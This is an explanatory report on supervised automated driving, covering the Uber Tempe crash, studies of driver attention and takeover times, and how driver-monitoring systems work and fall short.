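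*Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* proposes a design that lets drivers steer against the system without switching it off. In an article with the same title, the researchers argue that most cars on sale came from "robot-centered" development, in which engineers first designed the car to follow a lane and only later added ways to monitor the driver and let the driver override the system.

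*Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* (2026) tests a shared control system in a real car. A driver monitoring system triggers switches between ordinary power steering, shared control and full automation, and the driver feels what is happening through forces on the wheel. The controller intervenes only when necessary to keep the car within a safe part of the lane. In experiments on two use cases, the system reduced the risk of leaving the lane and made drivers more attentive.

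The gain in attentiveness matters more for this case, because over-reliance is the main worry with systems that steer by themselves. But a short experiment cannot show whether drivers would still be as attentive after a year. The design also depends on driver monitoring to choose the mode, so it inherits any weaknesses in that monitoring.

### The moral crumple zone

Keeping the driver at the controls also keeps control and responsibility with the same person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes what can happen when they are separated. When an automated system fails, a human operator who had limited control can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

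One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also put up with a recurring fault for weeks.

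Elish does not think this happens in every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. Blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. A moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident gets immediate publicity and it appears that the operator could have prevented it.

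Holding the driver of a supervised system responsible at all times keeps the law simple, but it can also draw attention away from a design that made the driver's lapse likely.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

Elish applied the idea to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its ADS struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat.

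Vasquez's job was to watch the road and the system, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. Operators also had to record unusual events on a tablet. The investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds:

| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
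|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg about 107 m ahead, then classifies her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" | Looking down |
| 3.9 s | Leaves a bend, 74 m from the point of impact | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises that a collision is imminent but suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 s | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
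| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 s | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The software did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It also discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator respond. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent a crash, not if it could only make the crash less severe.

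An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. But her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging app on another phone while the programme played on a phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

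Several of Uber's decisions had made a lapse more likely or more dangerous:

- In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more test cars. The second operator had recorded events and could also have spotted hazards or reminded the driver to watch.
- It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest.
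- It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that it had reviewed any of Vasquez's before the crash.

The second decision supports using assistance as a backup. The car already had a system that might have saved Herzberg, but Uber relied on a person's attention instead. By the time testing resumed nine months later, Uber had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command would take priority, so both systems could run together.

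The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. The commentary site Visual Expert calls it surprising that the NTSB nevertheless named only the operator's failure as the probable cause.

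Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

The crash only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had a clear view, a working brake and enough time, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments. Elish also wrote before the NTSB published its final findings about the phone. Vasquez therefore deserved some of the blame. But Uber controlled how likely a lapse was and whether it would be fatal, and it faced no criminal penalty for those decisions.

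An untrained owner might supervise a private car less well than Vasquez, who had at least three weeks' training and was paid to watch. But Uber's car did not monitor her attention in real time, which European rules now require of supervised systems.

### What manual driving costs

Defenders of supervised systems reply that people misuse manual control too. PARTS cites 40,901 deaths on American roads in 2023, when people did most of the driving. Drivers speed, text, drink and doze even in cars that need their full attention. Emergency braking cannot fully make up for this, and the study suggests that high speeds and impaired drivers may explain why it prevents a smaller share of the worst crashes.

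Continuous assistance may also make driving less tiring. The Google volunteer who had energy to spare after her commute is only an anecdote, but Bainbridge cites better evidence. In an experiment by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. This suggests that help is most valuable when the driver is busy, yet carmakers first offered hands-off driving on motorways, where drivers usually have less to do.

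The lane-departure figures modestly support the reply. Cars with lane centring left the road 4.4% less often than cars with no lane assistance, but cars with only lane warning and lane keeping did about as well. Continuous steering therefore seems to add little to a system that intervenes only near the edge of the lane.

However, the study recorded which features a car had, not whether they were on. If drivers used lane assistance for a fifth of their driving and crashes were spread evenly, a 4.4% reduction overall would mean a 22% reduction while it was active. The benefit of continuous steering could therefore be much larger than the table shows.

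The hardest case for those who want to keep the driver at the controls is a driver who falls asleep on a motorway at night. A supervised system that meets UN Regulation 171 would hold the lane, sound warnings and bring the car to a stop. An ordinary car might only nudge the wheel before it left the road. But a carmaker could offer the same emergency stop as a backup in a car that the driver otherwise steers.

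## Whether drivers can stay attentive and take over in time

When a carmaker relies on the driver as the backup, the driver must notice a hazard, realise that the car won't respond to it, and act correctly in time. Suppose the software has not detected a van that has broken down in the lane ahead. One driver may be looking at a phone and never see the van. Another may be looking straight at it without realising that the car isn't going to stop. A third may realise only a second before impact and brake too late, or swerve into the car alongside.

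A driver supervising an automated system can fail by looking at a phone, or by watching a hazard without responding to it. A warning to look up helps in the first case but does little in the second. At Level 3, safety depends more on how quickly and how well the fallback user responds to a takeover request.

### Keeping watch when little happens

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed targets late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and report the rare double steps. Within about half an hour they began to miss more of them, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching comes from this work. Alexander Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, still cites Mackworth as evidence that people are bad at sustained monitoring.

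Mackworth's volunteers had nothing to do except watch a dial, but a driver whose car is steering itself can use a phone or touchscreen, or eat. Lapses in cars may therefore come from choice as much as from fatigue, and a laboratory test cannot show how often drivers will choose to stop paying attention.

### What drivers do when the system is on

Naturalistic studies give a better idea of how drivers behave. Researchers install cameras and recorders in cars, let people drive as they normally would, and then note what they did, including "secondary tasks" such as texting or eating.

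*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) analysed two sets of recordings, one of drivers experienced with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance and one of drivers new to them. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the American research body that published the report, the experienced drivers had 50% higher odds of doing a secondary task with both systems on than without them, and 80% higher odds of doing one that needed their eyes or hands. They also looked away more often and for longer. A 50% increase in odds means a smaller increase in how often drivers did other tasks. For example, if they were doing something else in 40% of the moments sampled without the systems, they would be doing so in 50% of the moments sampled with them.

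By contrast, the people new to the systems did more secondary tasks and looked away more when driving manually, possibly because they did not yet trust the automation. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, where the researchers worked, concludes that experience leads to over-reliance, which may cancel some of the safety benefit. That is plausible, but the two groups were different people in separate projects, so they may have differed in more than experience.

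Following the same people over time avoids this problem. Reagan and colleagues (2021), at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), lent cars to 20 people for four weeks. Ten of them had a Volvo that could keep itself in the centre of the lane. By the end, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. However, the group was very small and the study was short. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes later work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found a more mixed pattern. Some drivers multitasked more as they grew comfortable with the system, while others were more distracted with it from the start.

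Other studies compare periods when the system was on with periods when it was available but off. Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, found that drivers looked away from the road for longer when it was on. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, found that drivers also started secondary tasks more often and spent a larger share of their time on them.

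Morando and colleagues (2021) studied where Tesla drivers looked before and after switching off Autopilot, Tesla's supervised system, on 290 occasions in ordinary motorway driving. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving. The most common were unrelated to driving and directed down or towards the centre screen, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds, the limit Mütze wants regulators to set. The handovers were routine, so the results show drivers' habits but not how they behave when something goes wrong.

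The evidence is mixed. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) reported that drivers in research cars did more secondary tasks as the weeks passed, whether or not the automation was on, so the recordings did not tie the increase to the system. The researchers suspected that drivers were simply getting used to multitasking in those cars. Yet in a survey for the same project, people with more experience of automation said they felt more comfortable about not monitoring it closely, a change in attitude that worries critics.

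Most of this research is also ageing. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety points out in *Prevalence of drowsy distracted driving while using partial driving automation* that earlier studies mostly tested the first versions of these systems, sometimes with drivers who barely knew the car. It has therefore partnered with Virginia Tech on a new comparison.

### Easier roads and self-selected drivers

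In a naturalistic study, drivers decide when to switch the system on, and they usually do so where driving is easy. This choice alone can make a system seem distracting even when it is harmless.

A hypothetical driver uses a phone in 20% of minutes on quiet motorways and 5% of minutes in heavy traffic, whether or not the system is on. The driver spends equal time in each, and has the system on for 80% of the quiet minutes and 20% of the busy ones. Recordings would show phone use in 17% of the minutes with the system on and 8% of those with it off. The system would appear to double phone use, although it has no effect on it.

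Researchers can reduce the distortion by comparing the same driver with the system on and off, and by leaving out roads where the system would not have worked. But traffic may still differ between those periods, because a system can be available in both light and heavy traffic.

Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a driver who wants to answer a message may switch the system on first. *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* describes earlier research in which experienced drivers often used the technology to help them do other things. Even then, the automation may have added to the distraction, because without it the driver might have waited to answer.

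Study participants may also differ from the average driver. People who buy these systems may enjoy gadgets more, and people who agree to have a camera in the car may be more careful than those who refuse. Google's volunteers knew about the camera and still had lapses in attention, so its presence may not affect drivers' behavior much.

Studies with different cars, drivers and comparisons have mostly found that drivers look away from the road more with the system on, so supervised systems probably cause some of this, though how much is far less certain. A randomised trial would give better evidence if the car signalled to drivers, at random moments on suitable roads, whether they could use the system.

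### Drivers who hit an obstacle they were watching

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied what happens when drivers do keep their eyes on the road. The Volvo Cars researchers tested 106 people in three experiments on a test track. The most informative results come from 76 of them, who supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. In reality, a safety driver in the back seat helped run the car, a method researchers call "Wizard of Oz".

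The participants knew about the system's limits. Sixteen had written instructions and the other 60 had classroom training, with examples of situations they would have to handle, such as objects in the lane. The researchers told them they could steer or brake at any time.

After 30 minutes the car came upon a rubbish bag or an inflatable car in its lane:

- About 11 seconds and 206 metres before reaching it, the driver could see the object for the first time from the top of a rise.
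- At about 8 seconds, the vehicle in front hid it again.
- At about 3 seconds and 60 metres, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed it.

The car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the videos to see what each driver had done. About half of those who crashed never started to steer, a third never put their hands on the wheel, and none braked. Yet the typical driver showed surprise more than seven seconds before reaching the object, and so did the typical driver who trusted the system. Failure to see the object was therefore not the problem for most drivers. In interviews afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with it.

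The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but some drivers still crashed. Drivers who looked away too often or for too long got a message on the instrument panel, and a stronger one if they ignored it. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, with reminders after 5 and 10 seconds if they let go. Nine of these 30 drivers crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to hold the wheel (26%). Drivers who had to hold the wheel also did not steer any earlier.

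Trust made much more difference. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust did, and they typically started to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for the high-trust group. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what drivers expect to see. An object in the road appears to grow as the car approaches, and a driver in manual control brakes when it grows faster than expected. A driver waiting for the car to brake lets the object grow larger before acting.

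These numbers have several limitations. The researchers asked about trust after the event, when drivers who had hit the bag had a motive to say they trusted the car. There was no other traffic, and some drivers may have thought the bag was not worth swerving for. The 28% is the share of drivers who failed at one deliberately difficult hazard, not an estimate of how often supervised systems crash. With only 76 people in the study, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

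Looking at the road without acting is partly connected to looking away from it. Around 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the previous half-hour. Perhaps they had already stopped thinking of themselves as drivers, and when they looked up just before the crash, they did so as a passenger would.

The hazard in this experiment was straight ahead, so hands-on rules may still help in other situations. If a system steered the wrong way, a driver already holding the wheel might correct it by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green that required drivers to hold the wheel if they ignored attention reminders. This requirement helped drivers catch a car drifting out of its lane.

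Victor and colleagues concluded that automation should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver has to stay active and share control. A hands-off system that performs almost perfectly for half an hour at a time still relies on the driver but doesn't make that role clear. Waymo takes the first approach, and the second is close to the argument for keeping the driver at the controls.

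### How long people take to respond

A Level 3 car is supposed to signal the driver to take over when needed, so researchers measure takeover time, usually from the signal to the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

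The researchers compared conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of cause than a comparison between studies.

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Having eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s slower |
| Having other traffic around* | 0.49 s slower |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Having more time available | 1.35 s slower |
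| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| Getting a takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Getting a sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

A handheld device delays takeover because the driver has to put it somewhere before taking the wheel. Available time also matters. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Drivers apparently take longer when they can, so takeover times reflect their willingness to hurry as well as their ability to respond quickly.

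Practice also helps. Participants took control one second faster the second time, but owners whose car rarely needs them to take over will get little practice.

The type of hazard drivers face after a takeover request also matters. In *When Context Dominates*, a simulator study by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), drivers encountered either a pedestrian or a crash scene while talking, doing a memory task or doing neither. The type of hazard affected the takeover more than the tasks did. Manoeuvres around the pedestrian took longer and varied more, perhaps because a pedestrian, unlike a wreck, may keep walking. Nobody in the experiment was holding a phone or reading, so the results don't show that distraction is harmless. Zhang and colleagues had likewise found that purely mental tasks had little effect.

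### The spread of takeover times

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examined how long people need to take over when nothing is wrong, for example when the car is about to leave the motorway. In a simulator, 26 people drove at 70 mph. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to take over or hand back control, which they were to do only when they felt it was safe. In one drive, they read *National Geographic* while the car drove itself.

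Participants took a median of 4.57 seconds to take over when they weren't reading a magazine and 6.06 seconds when they were. Individual times ranged from about 2 to nearly 26 seconds, and the slowest was from someone who wasn't reading. Participants knew that another request was always less than a minute away, unlike a commuter who has been absorbed in a film for half an hour.

Stanton argues in the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers have to accommodate the full range of takeover times, not just the mean or median. If a car allowed only the average time, a large minority of drivers would not be ready when it ran out. An average also doesn't show how slow some drivers are, and Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Zhang and colleagues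 found that the spread grows with the mean, so conditions that slow drivers on average also make their takeover times less predictable.

As a rough illustration, suppose that takeover times while reading followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, with the same median and interquartile range as in the experiment. About 4% of takeovers would then last more than ten seconds. With 100,000 takeover requests a day, drivers would fail to take over within ten seconds about 4,000 times a day. The true distribution had a fatter tail, because the slowest reader took 21 seconds, which would be practically impossible under a log-normal distribution. Drivers would presumably respond faster to a loud alarm, so the 4% figure does not predict what would happen in an emergency.

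The table shows how far a car travels at 130 km/h during takeovers of different lengths:

| Takeover | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Mean in Zhang and colleagues | 2.72 s | 98 m |
| Median while reading, Eriksson and Stanton | 6.06 s | 219 m |
| Ten seconds | 10 s | 361 m |
| Slowest while reading, Eriksson and Stanton | 20.99 s | 758 m |
| Slowest of all, Eriksson and Stanton | 25.75 s | 930 m |

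How dangerous these distances are depends on whether the car can keep driving safely until the driver takes over. A Level 3 system keeps driving after it issues a takeover request, and UN Regulation 157 normally requires it to wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop. A driver who needs 21 seconds would probably take over a car that is stationary or nearly so, which is dangerous on a motorway but much better than a car that nobody is driving. A supervised car that has not detected an obstacle issues no takeover request and does not avoid the obstacle. If a vehicle ahead swerved at 130 km/h and revealed a stationary car three seconds away, a driver who took 2.72 seconds to react would have about ten metres left.

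Designers also cannot always allow enough time for the slowest driver. Allowing 26 seconds for an unexpected obstacle at 130 km/h would require sensors with a range of nearly a kilometre. Planned handovers are easier because the car can use a map to locate the end of the motorway. Eriksson argues in the thesis that short notice has no benefit for roadworks or merging lanes that a navigation service already lists. Eriksson also warned in the university's article that too short a lead time, such as seven seconds, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly without needing to. A sensible rule would therefore set a long minimum lead time for foreseeable handovers and, like Regulation 157, leave sudden obstacles to the car.

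### First touch and regained control

A driver can put a hand on the wheel within two seconds and still not know that a motorcycle is alongside. Martens and Zhang note that their meta-analysis covered takeover time but not how well drivers drove afterward.

Drivers also need to readjust to steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that in manual driving the eyes continually guide the hands, and that automatic steering breaks this link. It describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people who had been using automatic steering drove less steadily after taking over, strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, which Eriksson's thesis reviews, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation disengaged without advance warning. A system that ends the handover at the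 driver's first touch may therefore stop steering before the driver is steering properly.

Wang and Zhou (2026) collected the largest recent set of road data for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. It contains 16,446 video clips of 364 drivers taking over from supervised systems, mostly in North America. They excluded clips in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, though usually by less than a tenth of a second.

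Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. The typical conflict took about two seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter lasted more than five.

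This measure makes drivers look somewhat worse than they are. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, braking at anything above 1.25 m/s² will prevent a collision. But the time to collision rises immediately only if the driver brakes at more than 2.5 m/s², which is the closing speed squared divided by the gap. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² will therefore avoid a collision, even though the time to collision keeps falling at first. The finding is good evidence that the risk doesn't end at takeover, but it doesn't show that four in five drivers reacted badly.

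Some drivers may have had to take over because the system did not properly detect the vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers and found that 43% involved a car rapidly approaching the vehicle ahead. In about 30% of these cases, that vehicle was clearly visible in the video but was missing from the recorded signals, or appeared there late or in the wrong form. The recordings cannot show whether a sensor, the software or the recording equipment was at fault. If it was a sensor or the software, the system failed without warning, and supervising drivers are meant to catch such failures.

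### What simulators, tracks and roads can show

Simulators let researchers repeat the same hazard exactly and expose people to crashes without hurting anyone. They are the best way to compare alarms, but they are less reliable for measuring absolute takeover times because participants know they are not in danger. Most studies still use simulators, and Zhang and colleagues counted only five studies in real cars among their 129. A presentation for L3Pilot, a European research project on automated driving, recommends that researchers move out of the simulator where they can.

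In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) tried the same task on a real road. Twelve people drove a Tesla with Autopilot on the M40 and M42 motorways in England, with a safety driver beside them, and took over when a prompt appeared on a screen. The median time to take over was 3.08 seconds, compared with 4.56 in the simulator, and the longest was 15.41 seconds, compared with 25.75.

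The faster takeovers on the road may not be due to real danger, because the two tests differed in other ways. The road drivers had done extra training and were supervising the car. In the simulator, people had to press a button on a tablet to take over, while in the Tesla they could brake, turn the wheel or push a lever. Finding the button may account for some of the extra second and a half in the simulator, and for some of the long times in Eriksson and Stanton's original experiment.

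The researchers also reported strong correlations between road and simulator times, and took them as support for using simulators to compare conditions. But they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them, and any two lists sorted this way tend to rise together. The correlations therefore show that the two distributions have a similar shape, but not that someone who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road.

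On a test track, the car and its movements are real, and researchers can put an obstacle in its way, as Victor and colleagues did. But there is little traffic, and participants know they are in an experiment. Some problems found in simulators may also be milder in real cars. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that, in simulator studies, people drove worse manually and swerved more aggressively after using automation, especially for long periods, but that nobody knew how far this applied to real driving.

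Researchers on public roads can study drivers in real traffic with real consequences, but they cannot stage a crash. They also tend to study people who are unlikely to fail. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors into real traffic jams in a car that appeared to drive itself at Level 3. The assessors kept watching the traffic although the design did not require it, but professional examiners on a short trip may be less likely to relax than other drivers. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Google reported that its trained test drivers responded to failures in 0.84 seconds on average. That average is weak evidence of how quickly the Google employees who napped on the way home would have responded.

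The sharpest disagreement is between test-track and on-road results. In Victor's track test, more than a quarter of drivers did too little or nothing to avoid an obstacle. In Wang and Zhou's road recordings, drivers usually took over before the system disengaged. The difference is partly because Wang and Zhou's collection includes only cases in which the driver took over. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed in Victor's test never steered and none of them braked, so on a real road they might have reached the obstacle with the system still on, leaving no takeover for Wang and Zhou's method to record.

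## Whether driver monitoring systems work

Driver monitoring systems detect only physical signs of attention, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes pointing at the windscreen, so they can classify an inattentive driver as attentive, or the reverse.

### From sensor to warning

The oldest method detects the driver's hands with a torque sensor in the steering column, which measures how hard the driver twists the wheel. The sensor picks up almost no signal from someone resting both hands lightly on the rim on a straight road, but a good one from someone who tugs the wheel now and then while reading a message. In the 37 minutes that Tesla's Autopilot was on before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, its sensor detected torque from the driver for only 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

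A capacitive steering wheel has electrodes under the rim. A hand changes the electric field around them, so the car can detect a light touch that doesn't turn the wheel. This prevents many false warnings, but the sensor cannot detect where the driver is looking.

Cameras come closer to measuring what matters. A typical system works in five steps:

1. Infrared lamps, invisible to the driver, light the face so that the camera works at night.
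2. Software finds the face in each image and works out which way the head is turned.
3. It locates the pupils, and often the reflections of the lamps on the eyes, and estimates the direction of gaze.
4. It extends that direction as a line through a three-dimensional model of the cabin and records which zone the line meets, such as the windscreen or the centre screen.
5. A timer runs while the gaze is outside the permitted zones, and a warning follows when it reaches the limit.

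In the fourth step, an error of five degrees in the estimated direction shifts the line by about 6 cm at a distance of 70 cm, which could be enough to confuse the bottom of the windscreen with the top of the dashboard. The method also gives no reliable distance, so it can't reliably distinguish a phone half a metre away from a lorry 50 metres away on the same line.

Many cameras also track eyelid closure, since long closures are a sign of drowsiness. Sunglasses that block infrared light can prevent cameras from measuring eyelid closure and estimating gaze. Drivers can also fool some systems of every type, and IIHS tests for this when it rates them.

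Ford's BlueCruise on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, for example, counts drivers as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a visual warning and a chime, though the chime comes three seconds later if the driver is looking at the instrument cluster. The warnings then become more urgent and add a signal the driver can feel, and finally the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a standstill.

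Looking at the windscreen for 0.2 seconds resets the timer, so a driver could in principle look away 96% of the time without a warning. UN Regulation 171, by contrast, requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances.

### How drivers learned Autopilot's reminders

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people adapt to reminders over a month. They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Each driver had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. The cars had cabin cameras, but Autopilot did not yet use them to monitor drivers and relied on steering torque instead.

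Autopilot's reminders began with a flashing blue light and a text message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. A tone followed, then two tones. At the last stage, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed, and the driver could not use Autopilot for the rest of the drive. The software could skip stages in some situations.

The volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. IIHS reported that in about half of these cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. These drivers were already doing what the warning was meant to achieve, but they weren't turning the wheel hard enough for the sensor to detect their hands.

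Over the month, drivers responded to warnings faster, and fewer warnings escalated in the second half of the study. But drivers also spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more, and the number of first-stage warnings rose. They had learned how long they could do something else before the car warned them, and how little they had to do to stop the warning. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if people are trained to think that paying attention means nudging the steering wheel, they will just nudge the wheel.

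There were only 16 lockouts, or one for every 750 miles with Autopilot on, and they became less frequent over time. Mueller and colleagues take the results as evidence that strong safeguards can shape behaviour, because drivers learned the rules the car enforced. That seems right, and it also means that drivers will learn bad habits if the car enforces badly chosen rules.

The study has no comparison group, so part of the increase in other activities could have come from drivers getting used to the car, as the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suspected in its own recordings. Tesla also updated the software several times during the project. With only 14 drivers, a few unusual people could account for much of the change. The finding about timing is harder to explain in these ways, because people would have no obvious reason to respond faster to the same signals and look away more unless they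 had learned the sequence.

### IIHS's ratings of safeguards

IIHS began rating the safeguards of supervised systems in March 2024. It looks at how a system monitors the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly the warnings escalate and what the car does if the driver never responds. It also considers whether the driver takes part in lane changes, whether the car can move off by itself after a long stop, and whether the driver can steer without switching the system off. A system loses credit if it works with the seat belt unfastened or with emergency braking turned off.

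The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rated none of the first 14 systems it tested "good" (Krisher, 2024, *Tesla rated ‘poor’ in automated driving safety test*). It rated one, a Lexus system, "acceptable", two "marginal" and eleven "poor", including Ford's BlueCruise and both Tesla systems.

The IIHS grades describe a system's safeguards and do not measure crash rates. A system could get a poor grade for lacking a seat-belt check even if its camera worked well. NTSB notes that Consumer Reports and IIHS rated some of the same vehicles differently, but that both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors. Manufacturers can also change warnings through a software update, so a grade from early 2024 may not apply to the same model in late 2026.

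### Stricter limits in Europe

The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. A camera has to follow the driver's gaze whether the driver or a supervised system is steering. The rule sets limits on how long the driver can look away, but the car only has to warn a driver who exceeds them. It does not have to slow down or lock the driver out of the supervised system.

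Euro NCAP, which gives new cars star ratings for safety, sets tougher conditions for its highest ratings. Its October 2025 protocol for 2026 ratings also covers repeated glances and phone use.

| | One long look away | Repeated short looks |
|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise in the 2022 Mach-E | 5 s | Not counted |
| UN Regulation 171 | 5 s | Manufacturer must address them |
| EU distraction rule | 3.5 s above 50 km/h, 6 s at 20–50 km/h | No fixed limit |
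| Euro NCAP | 3 s | 10 s in total within 30 s |

Under Euro NCAP's rule for repeated glances, the driver must look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. This is a larger improvement than the cut from five seconds to three. If a two-second look clears the whole count, a driver who alternated between just under three seconds away and two seconds on the road could look away nearly 60% of the time without a warning, compared with the 96% that BlueCruise allowed.

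Even three seconds may be too long. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after participants had looked back at the road. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond and had more collisions. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had none. The participants were driving manually, so the figures may not apply to a car that can brake for itself.

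### San Antonio: a distracted driver recorded as attentive

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E east from San Antonio with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane of the motorway, possibly because its driver was very drunk. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died.

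The distances below assume that the Ford kept that speed throughout.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s | 968 m | Gets an alert after at least 5 s looking away |
| 8 s | 267 m | Gets a second alert after at least 5 s looking away |
| 5 s | 167 m | Is looking at the centre screen |
| 3.6 s | 120 m | Looks at the road for 0.4 s |
| 3.2 s | 107 m | Looks at the screen for 1.6 s |
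| 1.6 s | 53 m | Looks at the road for 0.4 s |
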